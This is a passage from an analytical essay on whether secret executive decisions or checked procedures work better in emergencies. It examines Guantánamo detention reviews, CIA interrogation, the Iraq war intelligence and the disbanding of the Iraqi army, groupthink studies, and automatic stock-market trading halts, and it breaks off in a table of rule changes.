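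The judges in these cases asked where a statement had come from and whether anyone had tried to confirm it. They could do this without knowing more about terrorism than the Pentagon did. This weakens the argument that generalist judges have nothing to add in a security case, at least where the dispute is about who somebody is. It doesn't show that judges could choose targets or decide which plots deserve attention.

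The check soon weakened again. From mid-2010 the appeals court told trial judges to accept the government's evidence more readily, and in 2011 it required them to presume that intelligence reports accurately recorded what sources had told the government. The Seton Hall group found that detainees won only one of the next twelve cases. A court that must presume the record is accurate checks the government less than Holmes expects.

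Posner doubts that the courts made much difference. He writes that they gave the executive "a nearly free pass" for at least five to seven years, and that scholars disagree about whether their later resistance changed policy or coincided with changes the executive would have made anyway. The dates partly support him. By January 2007, before the 2008 rulings, the government had already released about 380 men, among them three children under sixteen. Diplomatic pressure and embarrassment probably explain many of these releases. But *Rasul* led the Pentagon to hold status hearings at Guantánamo, and the government dropped the embassy allegation only after almost seven years, when a judge was about to examine it.

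The United States has held about 780 men at Guantánamo as wartime detainees. Fifteen remained after it sent eleven Yemenis to Oman in January 2025.

### The danger of letting people go

The case for holding people without hearings is that a hearing might free someone dangerous. Mohammed al-Qahtani, a Saudi whom Pakistani forces caught near the Afghan border in December 2001, said he had gone to Afghanistan because he was interested in falcons. The FBI took until mid-2002 to match his fingerprints to those of a man whom an immigration inspector had turned away at Orlando airport in August 2001, while Mohamed Atta, the leader of the hijackers, was waiting there. Al-Qahtani was very probably meant to be the twentieth hijacker. At a hearing, three officers with no file on him might well have doubted his story and could have held him as a security risk, but they might also have believed him.

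Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army receives 1,000 captives, of whom 300 are dangerous. A quick hearing correctly clears 80% of the harmless men but mistakenly clears 10% of the dangerous ones, so the army frees 560 harmless men and 30 dangerous ones. About two thirds of the 410 men it keeps are dangerous, compared with 30% of the original captives. The share of interrogators' time spent on people who might know something would more than double. Counting only the harm from each kind of mistake, the hearing is worth holding unless freeing one dangerous man does more harm than wrongly imprisoning about nineteen harmless ones.

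Many officials in 2002 would have said that the need to prevent another attack easily outweighed the harm of detaining innocent people. Holmes answers that they considered only the harm to the prisoner, when wrongful detention also harms the country that detains him. It angers the communities whose tips the police need and helps the enemy to recruit. He is probably right that these harms exist, but he does not estimate their size, and a single attack on the scale of 11 September would outweigh a good deal of lost goodwill.

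Some released men went on to fight. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, reported that by early 2017 about 17% of the 714 men transferred from Guantánamo had returned to terrorism or insurgency. It suspected another 12% of doing so. Abdul Qayyum Zakir and Said al-Shihri were both released in 2007. Zakir became the Taliban's senior military commander, and al-Shihri became deputy leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

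These figures are a serious objection to the view that nearly all the prisoners were harmless. They are a poor argument for unchecked discretion, though, because the executive chose to release Zakir and al-Shihri without an order from any judge. The confirmed rate was about 21% for men who left before President Obama took office in January 2009, and under 6% for those who left afterwards. Obama had ordered several agencies to pool their files and review every prisoner, which may have improved the choices. The later group had also had less time to be caught fighting, and many of them were older. The word "returned" also assumes that each man had been a fighter before. Holmes warns that prison can turn an angry young man into a committed killer, and the statistics cannot separate such men from those who were already fighters when they were captured.

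Michael Mukasey, who became attorney general in 2007, warned that if courts reviewed the detention of terrorist suspects, the government might kill suspects rather than capture them. American drone strikes became much more frequent as Guantánamo stopped taking new detainees, although better aircraft and the growth of militant groups in Pakistan probably explain much of the increase. Mukasey's worry is still reasonable, because a government that faces strict rules for prisoners may take fewer.

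The law professor David Cole attacked the deference thesis more directly in *No Reason to Believe* (2008), a review of *Terror in the Balance*. He accused Posner and Vermeule of being deeply sceptical of judges and trusting presidents far too much. A president who fears blame for the next attack has good reason to overvalue security, and the people harmed by the mistake are usually foreigners or unpopular minorities, whom voters seldom defend.

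Posner expects elections to provide much of the restraint on presidents. He argues that a president may hide how a policy operates but cannot hide whether terrorists have killed civilians. That is true, and it gives presidents a strong reason to prevent attacks. But a year without an attack does not show voters which policy prevented one, or that soldiers bought a shopkeeper by mistake. Detainees at Guantánamo also have no vote in American elections. Holmes similarly objects that talk of trading liberty for security leaves out whose liberty and whose security are at stake, and he criticises Cole, too, for slipping into that language.

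### Who was left out of the decisions on interrogation

The second rule-book was Army Field Manual 34-52, which governed the questioning of prisoners and forbade coercion. Holmes describes how a small group around Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld set it aside, along with the minimum protections in Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions. The group did not consult the State Department's experts on the law of war, or the FBI agents who had the most experience of questioning terrorists. Some of the new methods came from a course that prepared American troops for capture by enemies who wanted false confessions rather than accurate information.

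Objections from inside the executive had an effect, but only until the people in charge bypassed them. Lawyers for the armed services raised concerns in November 2002, and the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs began a wider review, which the chairman halted at the request of the Pentagon's general counsel. Alberto Mora, the navy's top civilian lawyer, protested until Rumsfeld withdrew his approval of the harshest methods in January 2003. A working group then drew up new guidance under a legal opinion from Yoo, and the Pentagon completed the guidance without telling Mora.

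Urgency, the usual defence of harsh methods, fits al-Qahtani's case poorly. His harshest treatment began when he had been in custody for almost a year and most of what he knew was out of date. Holmes adds that it is very hard to show that coercion was necessary, even when it produced useful information. Its defenders would have to show that nobody could have obtained the same information in another way, for instance from a colleague who already had it or from an Arabic website that the interrogator could not read.

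In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its study of the CIA's secret prisons. The committee counted 119 detainees, though the CIA had said for years that there were fewer than 100. At least 26 of them had not met the government's standard for detention. The committee also examined twenty of the CIA's most prominent claims that its interrogation methods had stopped a plot or led to a capture, and found every one wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases the detainee's information had played no part in the success. In others the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had provided it before the coercion began.

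In its reply, written in 2013, the CIA admitted that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had kept poor records and had too seldom held anyone responsible for serious mistakes. But it insisted that the detainees had given information that helped to disrupt plots, capture terrorists and save lives. It said nobody could know whether gentler questioning would have worked as well. Republicans on the committee objected that its staff had read millions of pages of documents but interviewed none of the officers involved, at first because prosecutors were investigating some of them. This is a real weakness in the study, since documents rarely record everything an analyst had in mind. The CIA's answer also undermines the case for coercion, which cannot be justified as necessary if nobody can know whether it was.

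The coercion also made trials harder. In 2009 the official in charge of the military courts at Guantánamo said she had refused to send al-Qahtani's case to trial because his interrogators had tortured him. Holmes thought proper treatment would have allowed public trials of the men behind 11 September within about a year of their capture. Their case had still not come to trial in July 2025, when a federal appeals court threw out plea agreements with three of them.

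### Rules that nobody outside could check

A lack of rules did not cause these failures. CIA officers had the detailed protocols that Posner mentions, and they sought approval from lawyers and headquarters. Posner suggests that the problem, if there was one, was that nobody outside the executive helped develop the protocols.

That diagnosis is nearly right, but the army's rules also came from the executive, since officers wrote the interrogation manual and the regulation on tribunals. The difference was in who could see the rules and object to them. The manual was public, so Congress, the courts and the Red Cross could compare it with what soldiers did. The officers who wrote it were also not seeking permission for a specific action they wanted to take soon.

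Far fewer people read the CIA's protocols. The Office of Legal Counsel approved them based on facts the agency supplied, many of which the Senate committee found to be wrong. The lawyers asked for reasons but did not test the ones they received. Posner describes the office as an enabler, whose approval extends what a president can do, and that description fits here. Powell, who had praised the law of war for improving decisions in 1991, was by then secretary of state. According to CIA records cited by the committee, even he received no full briefing until September 2003, and one CIA email reported a fear at the White House that he would "blow his stack".

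The CIA's inspector general was closer to the kind of reader Holmes has in mind, because he worked inside the agency but had a legal duty to report to Congress. His 2004 review found no evidence that the plots uncovered in the programme had been imminent, and it questioned how well anyone had measured the results. He could do this work in secret, so Posner's worry about leaks does not justify doing without a reviewer who has access to the files. But secrecy limited the review's effect, because few people could read it, and the programme continued in a reduced form.

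Holmes argues that closed decision-making also exposes a government to liars. The public case for invading Iraq included one detainee's false testimony. In an essay quoted in a profile by NYU Law, where he teaches, Holmes wrote that the administration had gained the flexibility "to shoot first and aim afterward".

In 2006 the army published its new interrogation manual in full, after dropping a plan to keep part of it secret. Posner's objection to publishing such rules applies to this manual. Obama made the manual binding on the CIA in 2009 by executive order, which a later president could have revoked. In 2015 Congress wrote the requirement into law, after the Senate voted 78 to 21 for it. The law also requires the government to notify the Red Cross promptly of any detainee it holds in an armed conflict, and to let Red Cross staff visit the detainee.

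## The decisions on Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, eighteen months after the attacks of 11 September. Holmes calls the decision to invade the most disastrous result of the Bush administration's hostility to adversarial decision-making. The decision is a good test of his argument because nobody had to make it in minutes. The administration could have consulted anyone it liked, Congress had time for hearings, and United Nations inspectors spent almost four months in Iraq before the war.

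President Bush's main argument was that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding a nuclear programme and might arm al-Qaeda. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

### How false claims got through

In September 2002, Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment. The administration had not requested one. These estimates often take months, but the agencies wrote this one in about three weeks so that Congress would have it before voting on the war. In 2004 the committee concluded unanimously that most of the estimate's major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it.

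One source was an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany and claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans would not give American interrogators direct access to him, but the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still circulated about 100 reports of what he said. In 2011 he admitted that he had made up his story.

A second defector, whom an exile group had introduced to the Pentagon, also described mobile laboratories. When the Defense Intelligence Agency found that a source was a fabricator, its procedure was to issue a notice saying so and withdraw his reporting. The agency issued the notice in May 2002 but failed to withdraw the defector's original report. Analysts therefore used the report in the October estimate, and Secretary of State Colin Powell cited the man to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

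The claim that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons came from Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a prisoner who was being tortured in Egypt when he made it. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in February 2002 that he was probably misleading his questioners, because he could not give details. Bush repeated the claim in a speech that October, three days before the House voted on the war. Al-Libi retracted it in 2004.

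Staff working for Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, bypassed the intelligence agencies. They put together their own case that Iraq and al-Qaeda had cooperated closely, and presented it to White House officials in September 2002. One slide criticised the agencies' methods. Feith's staff had left that slide out when they briefed George Tenet, the head of the CIA, a month earlier, so he had no chance to answer it. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the staff's work was lawful but inappropriate.

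The intelligence agencies shared the blame with the White House. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgments, though Bush had not asked it to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate committee blamed a shared presumption that the weapons existed. The agencies had formal ways to challenge it, such as appointing a devil's advocate, but the committee found that they were too sure of themselves to use them. This is a serious problem for second-order rules that people may invoke at their discretion, because those who most need a second opinion may see no reason to ask for one.

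### Like-minded officials behind closed doors

Holmes argues that a small group of like-minded officials fixed on the danger that Saddam would give al-Qaeda a terrible weapon, and stopped comparing it with other dangers. He writes that even a one per cent chance of this could not justify committing most of the country's security resources to Iraq without asking what other catastrophes were equally likely. An Arabic-speaking CIA officer posted to Baghdad, for example, could not also look for al-Qaeda elsewhere.

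Holmes thinks isolation also made the group easy to fool. Machiavelli had warned princes that exiles want to go home so badly that they believe many false things and invent others. Cuban exiles had misled the Kennedy administration about Fidel Castro's unpopularity before the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Holmes proposes calling this kind of capture "the Chalabi effect", after Ahmed Chalabi, who led the Iraqi exile group that introduced the second defector. The evidence about Chalabi's influence is mixed. The Silberman–Robb commission found that his group's sources had little effect on the agencies' assessments and that Curveball was not one of those sources, but the Senate committee later concluded that the group had more influence.

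According to Holmes, none of the many books and articles on the approach to war had found any trace of a serious debate about its pros and cons, even inside the executive. Participants' accounts largely support him. Tenet wrote in his memoirs that there was "never a serious debate that I know of within the administration" about whether the threat was imminent. Richard Haass, the State Department's director of policy planning, recalled raising his doubts with Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in July 2002, and hearing that the president had already made up his mind. Holmes overstates the case slightly, because Powell warned Bush about the consequences of an invasion that August and helped persuade him to take the matter to the United Nations. But Powell's intervention had much more effect on how the country went to war than on whether it did.

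Secrecy shut out other departments as well as Congress. According to Holmes, officials in the Pentagon and the vice president's office kept major decisions from the State Department until it was too late to reverse them. Drawing on his colleague David Golove, he adds that congressional oversight can let experts in separate agencies hear one another. Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes shows why this might matter. The CIA thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, while the Energy Department's specialists, who knew far more about enrichment, thought Iraq probably wanted them for something else. An open hearing might have given the specialists' view the prominence it deserved. But the estimate that Congress received included their view, so it is harder to blame secrecy for what Congress did next.

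### Congress votes for the war

The House authorised the war by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October 2002, and the Senate did so by 77 to 23 early the next morning. This is the hardest fact for the liberal reply to explain, because the constitution gave legislators outside the administration the power to refuse, and they approved the war after debating it for days.

Holmes replies that the administration formally followed the procedure but defeated its purpose, which is to stop bad policies by making the president justify them. Members of Congress did not want responsibility for so large a decision. Many voters believed Saddam was behind the attacks of 11 September, and would probably have punished anyone who opposed retaliating against him. Holmes also thinks Congress might have refused if officials had not deliberately deceived some of its key members. He cites the journalist Barton Gellman's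 biography of Vice President Cheney, which describes how Cheney won over Dick Armey, the sceptical Republican leader in the House, in a private briefing. Armey later said Cheney had misled him.

Congress was misinformed, but that only partly excuses it. In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the administration's public statements with what the agencies had been reporting. Most of the statements about weapons matched the agencies' reports, including their mistakes, but left out the disagreements. The statements that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners did not match the reports, so officials misled Congress on that subject.

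The classified estimate, which members of Congress could have read, ran to more than 90 pages and included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, read it and voted against the war. Five of the committee's nine Democrats voted no, compared with 16 of the other 41 Democrats in the Senate. These numbers are too small to prove that better information changed votes, and the four committee Democrats who voted yes had access to the same material.

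The timing of the vote may have mattered as much as the information. It took place less than four weeks before the midterm elections. Bush's father had waited until after the 1990 midterms to ask for authority to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the Senate gave it by only 52 to 47.

The 2002 vote also came five months before the invasion, and the best evidence arrived between the two. UN inspectors returned in November and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding the weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, said they had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Congress had no second vote scheduled to consider this evidence. Senator Carl Levin had proposed making the president return to Congress before going to war without UN approval, but the Senate rejected this by 75 votes to 24. The House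 rejected a similar proposal from John Spratt by 270 to 155.

A second vote in March would have resembled the repeated votes in Ackerman's scheme. It probably would not have stopped the war, because more than 200,000 American troops were already in the region and withdrawing them would have looked like a defeat. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the intelligence failure, thought that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. Holmes says in an NYU Law profile that robust review by Congress could have prevented the war. That is possible, but Congress already had most of the means to conduct such a review. Its members lacked a reason to use them, and a constitution cannot easily give them one.

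### The order to dissolve the Iraqi army

On 12 March 2003, a week before the invasion, Bush and his National Security Council agreed to keep most of Iraq's regular army and use it for reconstruction. On 23 May Paul Bremer, who had arrived in Baghdad eleven days earlier to run the occupation, signed an order dissolving the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. The order put several hundred thousand armed and trained men out of work.

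Bremer and his adviser Walter Slocombe discussed the order with Feith, and Bremer sent a draft to Defense Secretary Rumsfeld. He also told Bush about it the day before he signed, in a letter and at a meeting by video link. But nobody gave the National Security Council a paper comparing the new plan with the one it had approved in March. Powell, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was in Paris and said nobody had asked for his advice. By his account, when he telephoned Rice, she said the order had surprised her too. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said nobody had asked the chiefs for a recommendation either.

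Bush later told a biographer that the policy had been to keep the army intact, and that he could not remember how he had reacted to the change. Bremer responded by releasing his letter to Bush and Bush's friendly reply. Holmes points out that Rumsfeld could not remember how the decision came about either, and attributes this partly to secrecy and partly to a wish for deniability. But a busy president who trusted his envoy might also have approved the order without much scrutiny.

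Bremer had a serious case for the order to dissolve the Iraqi army. He argued that the army no longer existed, because the conscripts, most of them Shia, had gone home and looters had stripped the barracks. Recalling the Sunni-dominated officer corps might also have turned Kurds and Shia against the occupation. But an American colonel, Paul Hughes, had been negotiating with former officers who offered to bring their men back, and he learned of the order from the news.

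Former soldiers protested in Baghdad within days, and on 18 June American troops shot and killed two of them. The following week Bremer announced monthly payments for up to 250,000 ex-soldiers. Some former officers joined the insurgency, though it might have grown anyway. But leaving the men without pay for a month was a clear mistake, and someone at a proper meeting would probably have asked how they would support themselves.

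This case supports required deliberation more strongly than the decision to invade does. People inside the government had the relevant knowledge, and there was time to collect it, which would have taken days. A rule that nobody may reverse a National Security Council decision without bringing it back to the council would have been enough. The rule would not have needed a judge or a vote in Congress, so Posner and Vermeule could support it without giving up the deference thesis.

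### Do better procedures lead to better outcomes?

A single war cannot show whether careful procedure usually leads to better decisions. The psychologist Irving Janis tried to answer that question by comparing crises. In the early 1970s he popularised the term *groupthink* for what happens when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. His best-known example was the Bay of Pigs invasion. Schafer and Crichlow (2010) recount in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* that after the invasion President Kennedy told some advisers to challenge assumptions, brought in outside experts and left some meetings so that people would speak freely. Janis credited these changes with the better handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

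But Janis had chosen cases that he already regarded as successes or failures, and then judged the procedures himself. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tried to do better. They took 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War and checked each for seven faults. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, list the faults as follows:

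- considering too few alternatives
- considering too few objectives
- not re-examining the preferred choice
- not re-examining rejected choices
- searching poorly for information
- processing information selectively
- making no contingency plans

Outside experts rated how each crisis had turned out. The more faults there were, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests, and the more likely international conflict was to have increased.

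With only 19 cases, even an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The scores also depend on what historians knew. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), Welch re-examined the missile crisis, the best-documented of the 19, and argued that Herek and his colleagues had relied on sources that new evidence showed to be incomplete. He also questioned their criteria and conclusions. They rejected his reassessment in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

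The missile crisis gives some support to Welch's doubts. Although it is the model case of good deliberation, Kennedy helped to end it by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. He settled this with a few advisers and kept it from Congress and from most of the committee whose open discussion Janis admired.

Hindsight is a deeper problem, because people examine disasters more closely than successes. Suppose every decision contains four of the seven faults, however it turns out. If books on failures reveal 90% of the faults and books on successes reveal half, researchers will count an average of 3.6 faults in the failures and 2 in the successes. Bad procedure will then seem to go with bad outcomes, even though procedure makes no difference in this example.

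Schafer and Crichlow removed part of this problem. For their book, they selected 39 foreign-policy decisions from nine administrations without first sorting them into successes and failures. Experts who did not know the hypotheses rated the outcomes. Schafer and Crichlow scored the procedures themselves, using definitions fixed in advance. For instance, they counted an information search as poor if the group failed, whether from arrogance, ignorance or misplaced deference, to pursue available information it needed to judge its options. They found that better procedure made a good outcome more likely, though there were exceptions in both directions. Their chapter on Iraq describes officials who disregarded experts on the region and gave almost no thought to the costs of the war.

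This is better evidence than Janis had, but it is still subject to hindsight. Schafer and Crichlow knew the outcome of each case when they scored the procedures, and the memoirs and histories they relied on were also written after the outcomes were known. Easy problems may also produce both orderly meetings and good results.

Schafer and Crichlow's earlier study of 31 decisions, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), found that the structure of the group and the way it handled information were related to outcomes, but stress and shortage of time made very little difference. This result is awkward for both sides of the dispute over emergencies, because both expect haste to matter, though for opposite reasons. However, even the fastest of these decisions probably took much longer than the ones that air traffic controllers had to make on 11 September.

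It is also unclear whether like-mindedness causes the trouble, as Holmes believes. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), a reanalysis of the 19 crises, links faulty decisions to a lack of methodical procedures and impartial leadership, but not to how similar the members were. But a study by Clark McCauley, summarised in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), identified similarity as one of the best predictors of groupthink, along with isolation and a leader who promotes a favoured option. McCauley's study covered only eight decisions.

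Experiments avoid hindsight, though the stakes are much lower. Aldag and Fuller describe one from 1977 in which teams of students had to resolve a staffing crisis at a school. Some leaders had been trained to invite discussion and others to press for their own solution. The teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. It made no difference whether the members already knew one another. This suggests that a rule requiring leaders to hold back their own view could help even a group of friends.

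Such a rule would help less if everyone started from the same false belief. The political scientist George Edwards argues in *Prisoners of Their Premises* that many policy disasters begin when leaders define the problem using assumptions they never examine. Landau-Wells, Casler and colleagues (2024) discuss this explanation for catastrophic decisions in their symposium on the book. The explanation fits Iraq well. Even governments that opposed the war, such as France and Germany, suspected that Saddam still had some banned weapons, so consulting them would not have entirely removed the mistake.

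A rule set in advance might have made US officials less sure about Iraq's weapons. In the October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they were too certain of their judgments.

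## Automatic trading halts in market crashes

Since 1988, American stock exchanges have had rules, known as circuit breakers, that stop all trading when prices fall by a set amount. They take effect before anyone has time to deliberate. Share prices have crashed often enough for regulators to try a rule, see it fail and rewrite it.

Automatic trading halts date from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6% in a day. A presidential task force concluded that markets in such a crash will stop working anyway, so planning the stoppage is better than leaving it to "chaos and system failure".

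### How a halt works

The American rule now follows the S&P 500, a broader index of about 500 companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock and options exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings a second 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two triggers do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and their industry advisers, describes how a halt works. A computer checks the index every second, and when the index reaches a trigger, automatic messages stop trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. Traders can still cancel orders and, on most exchanges, enter new ones. Each share then reopens with an auction, which matches the waiting buyers and sellers at a single price.

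When bad news pushes prices down, a trading halt gives traders time to work out what the news means. Prices can also fall because there are briefly too few buyers, so people sell for much less than someone would have paid a few minutes later. A halt gives those buyers time to arrive.

Nobody at an exchange can waive the halt once the index reaches the trigger. Officials have more freedom to stop trading than to continue it. The New York Stock Exchange stayed shut for several days after 11 September 2001 even though prices had not fallen. Officials also have some discretion over reopening. On 18 March 2020, the exchange temporarily gave itself discretion to assist the auction for any share that had not reopened by 3:30 p.m., according to the *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2020) from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock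 markets.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment fund started selling 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts that track the S&P 500), worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading regardless of price, so it sold faster as panicky trading increased. The firms that buy such contracts to resell them quickly could not absorb an order that size. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that these firms never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them.

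By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports. By 3:08, the price was almost back where it had started.

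The five-second pause was too short for a trading desk to discuss what to do. According to the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), the pause "worked effectively" because it let buyers' electronic orders come in, which means it gave other computers time to respond. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally that followed, but CME was evaluating its own software, and buyers might have returned at that moment anyway.

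Individual shares provide a rough comparison, because no coordinated pause protected them. Their buyers also disappeared, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades, some at a penny a share, went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The committee doubted that a five-second halt would be enough if the bad news were real. Many firms' programs had shut themselves down that afternoon until senior staff could review what was happening, and such a review takes longer than five seconds.

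The market-wide halt never took effect. The Dow fell about 9%, just short of the 10% then required, and after 2:30 even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

### More than a thousand halts on 24 August 2015

After the flash crash, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares. At first, a 10% move within five minutes triggered a pause, so a single mistyped order could stop trading. From 2013, regulators replaced this trigger with moving price bands. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) explains how the bands work. Nobody may trade a share outside a band around its average price over roughly the previous five minutes. If the best available price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses.

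Automatic halts worked badly on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy caused heavy selling at the opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts. More than 80% were in exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of other assets but trade like a share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but to do so they must know that value. At 9:35, five minutes after the opening, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, so many traders could not value the funds and stopped buying them.

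The halts then interfered with the recovery. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* reports that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. Some funds resumed trading after five minutes and were halted again almost immediately because the prices of their underlying shares were still unstable. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, complained that the exchanges' different reopening procedures added to "confusion and uncertainty".

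The halts were partly a symptom of other problems, though. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace them to a surge in trading and a shortage of standing orders, which would have caused trouble even without halts. And a pause at least prevents people from selling a fund at an absurd price.

The market-wide halt failed again, for a different reason. The official index uses the previous closing price for any share that has not opened yet. It therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%, according to the SEC staff summary reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, while the shares in the index had lost about 8% at current prices, enough to pass the 7% trigger.

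### China and the magnet effect

A trigger may cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which pushes prices towards the trigger. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The best-known example is the market-wide rule that China introduced on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and about six minutes later the index was down 7%. On 7 January it was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and fell to the 7% limit within a minute or two of the restart, so the market traded for less than a quarter of an hour that day. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule, which had lasted four trading days.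 The commission denied that the rule was the main cause of the crash but acknowledged a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it closer.

The design made the effect likely because, after the first halt, anyone who needed cash that day had to sell before the index lost another two percentage points. But Chinese shares had other reasons to fall, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

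American regulators had run into the same problem in 1997, 18 years before China adopted much the same rules. On 27 October that year, a 4.5% fall in the Dow set off the first market-wide halt under the American rules. When trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow dropped to the second trigger within 24 minutes, and the market closed for the day with the Dow down about 7%. According to the MWCB Working Group, people later suspected that the triggers were too low and too close together, and that the threat of closure had added to the selling.

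Limits on individual shares offer more cases to study. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), Cho and colleagues examined the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share's price could not move more than 7% in a day. Prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they fell faster as they approached the lower one. This is some evidence against panic as the cause, since panic should matter more when prices are falling.

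### Four halts in March 2020

In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited China's experience and recommended raising the first American trigger from 7% to 10%. The trigger stayed at 7%, and market falls during the pandemic set it off four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
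| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. All the shares in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices then fluctuated less from second to second. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, likewise found that selling pressure eased on average after trading resumed. Both were assessing rules that exchanges run, and neither could observe the same crash without a halt. The index also fell further after every halt and closed below the trigger on three of the four days. The virus was real bad news and prices had to fall, so these further falls do not mean the halts failed. Prices did not bottom out until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many bonds as necessary.

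The group also rejected the magnet effect at 7%, arguing that neither trigger seemed to attract the index because it fell past 7% and stopped before 13%. This argument is weak because the magnet effect is about how fast people sell as the index approaches the trigger, and a later fall is little evidence of that. The index fell at least 6% on five days and reached 7% on four of them, which is consistent with a magnet effect but also with a terrible month. The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, so traders had no time to rush to sell before it.

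A more recent case is slight evidence against the magnet effect. On 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell about 6% but did not reach the 7% trigger. The American and Chinese experiences are compatible if traders mainly fear being unable to sell until the next day. American traders would then have little reason to rush, because the 7% trigger pauses trading for only 15 minutes and the next trigger is six points further down. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which closes the market and which the index has never reached.

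South Korea has since provided many more cases. Trading stops for 20 minutes if the KOSPI, the country's main index, falls 8% for more than a minute, with further triggers at 15% and 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The index hit the first trigger on 28 July 2026, as investors sold technology shares. Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026) reports that it still closed 10.84% down. Trading stopped again the next day, for the eighth time that year. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) attributes another halt, on 6 November, to the same kind of selling. A halt evidently does not stop a fall when investors have changed their minds about what companies are worth.

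### How the rules changed

Holmes's argument depends on people learning from earlier emergencies, and American regulators revised their rules after almost every bad day.

| Change | Problem behind it |
|---|---|
| 1988: halts of one and two hours when the Dow falls 250 and 400 points, then 12% and 19% | The 1987 crash, with no planned halt |
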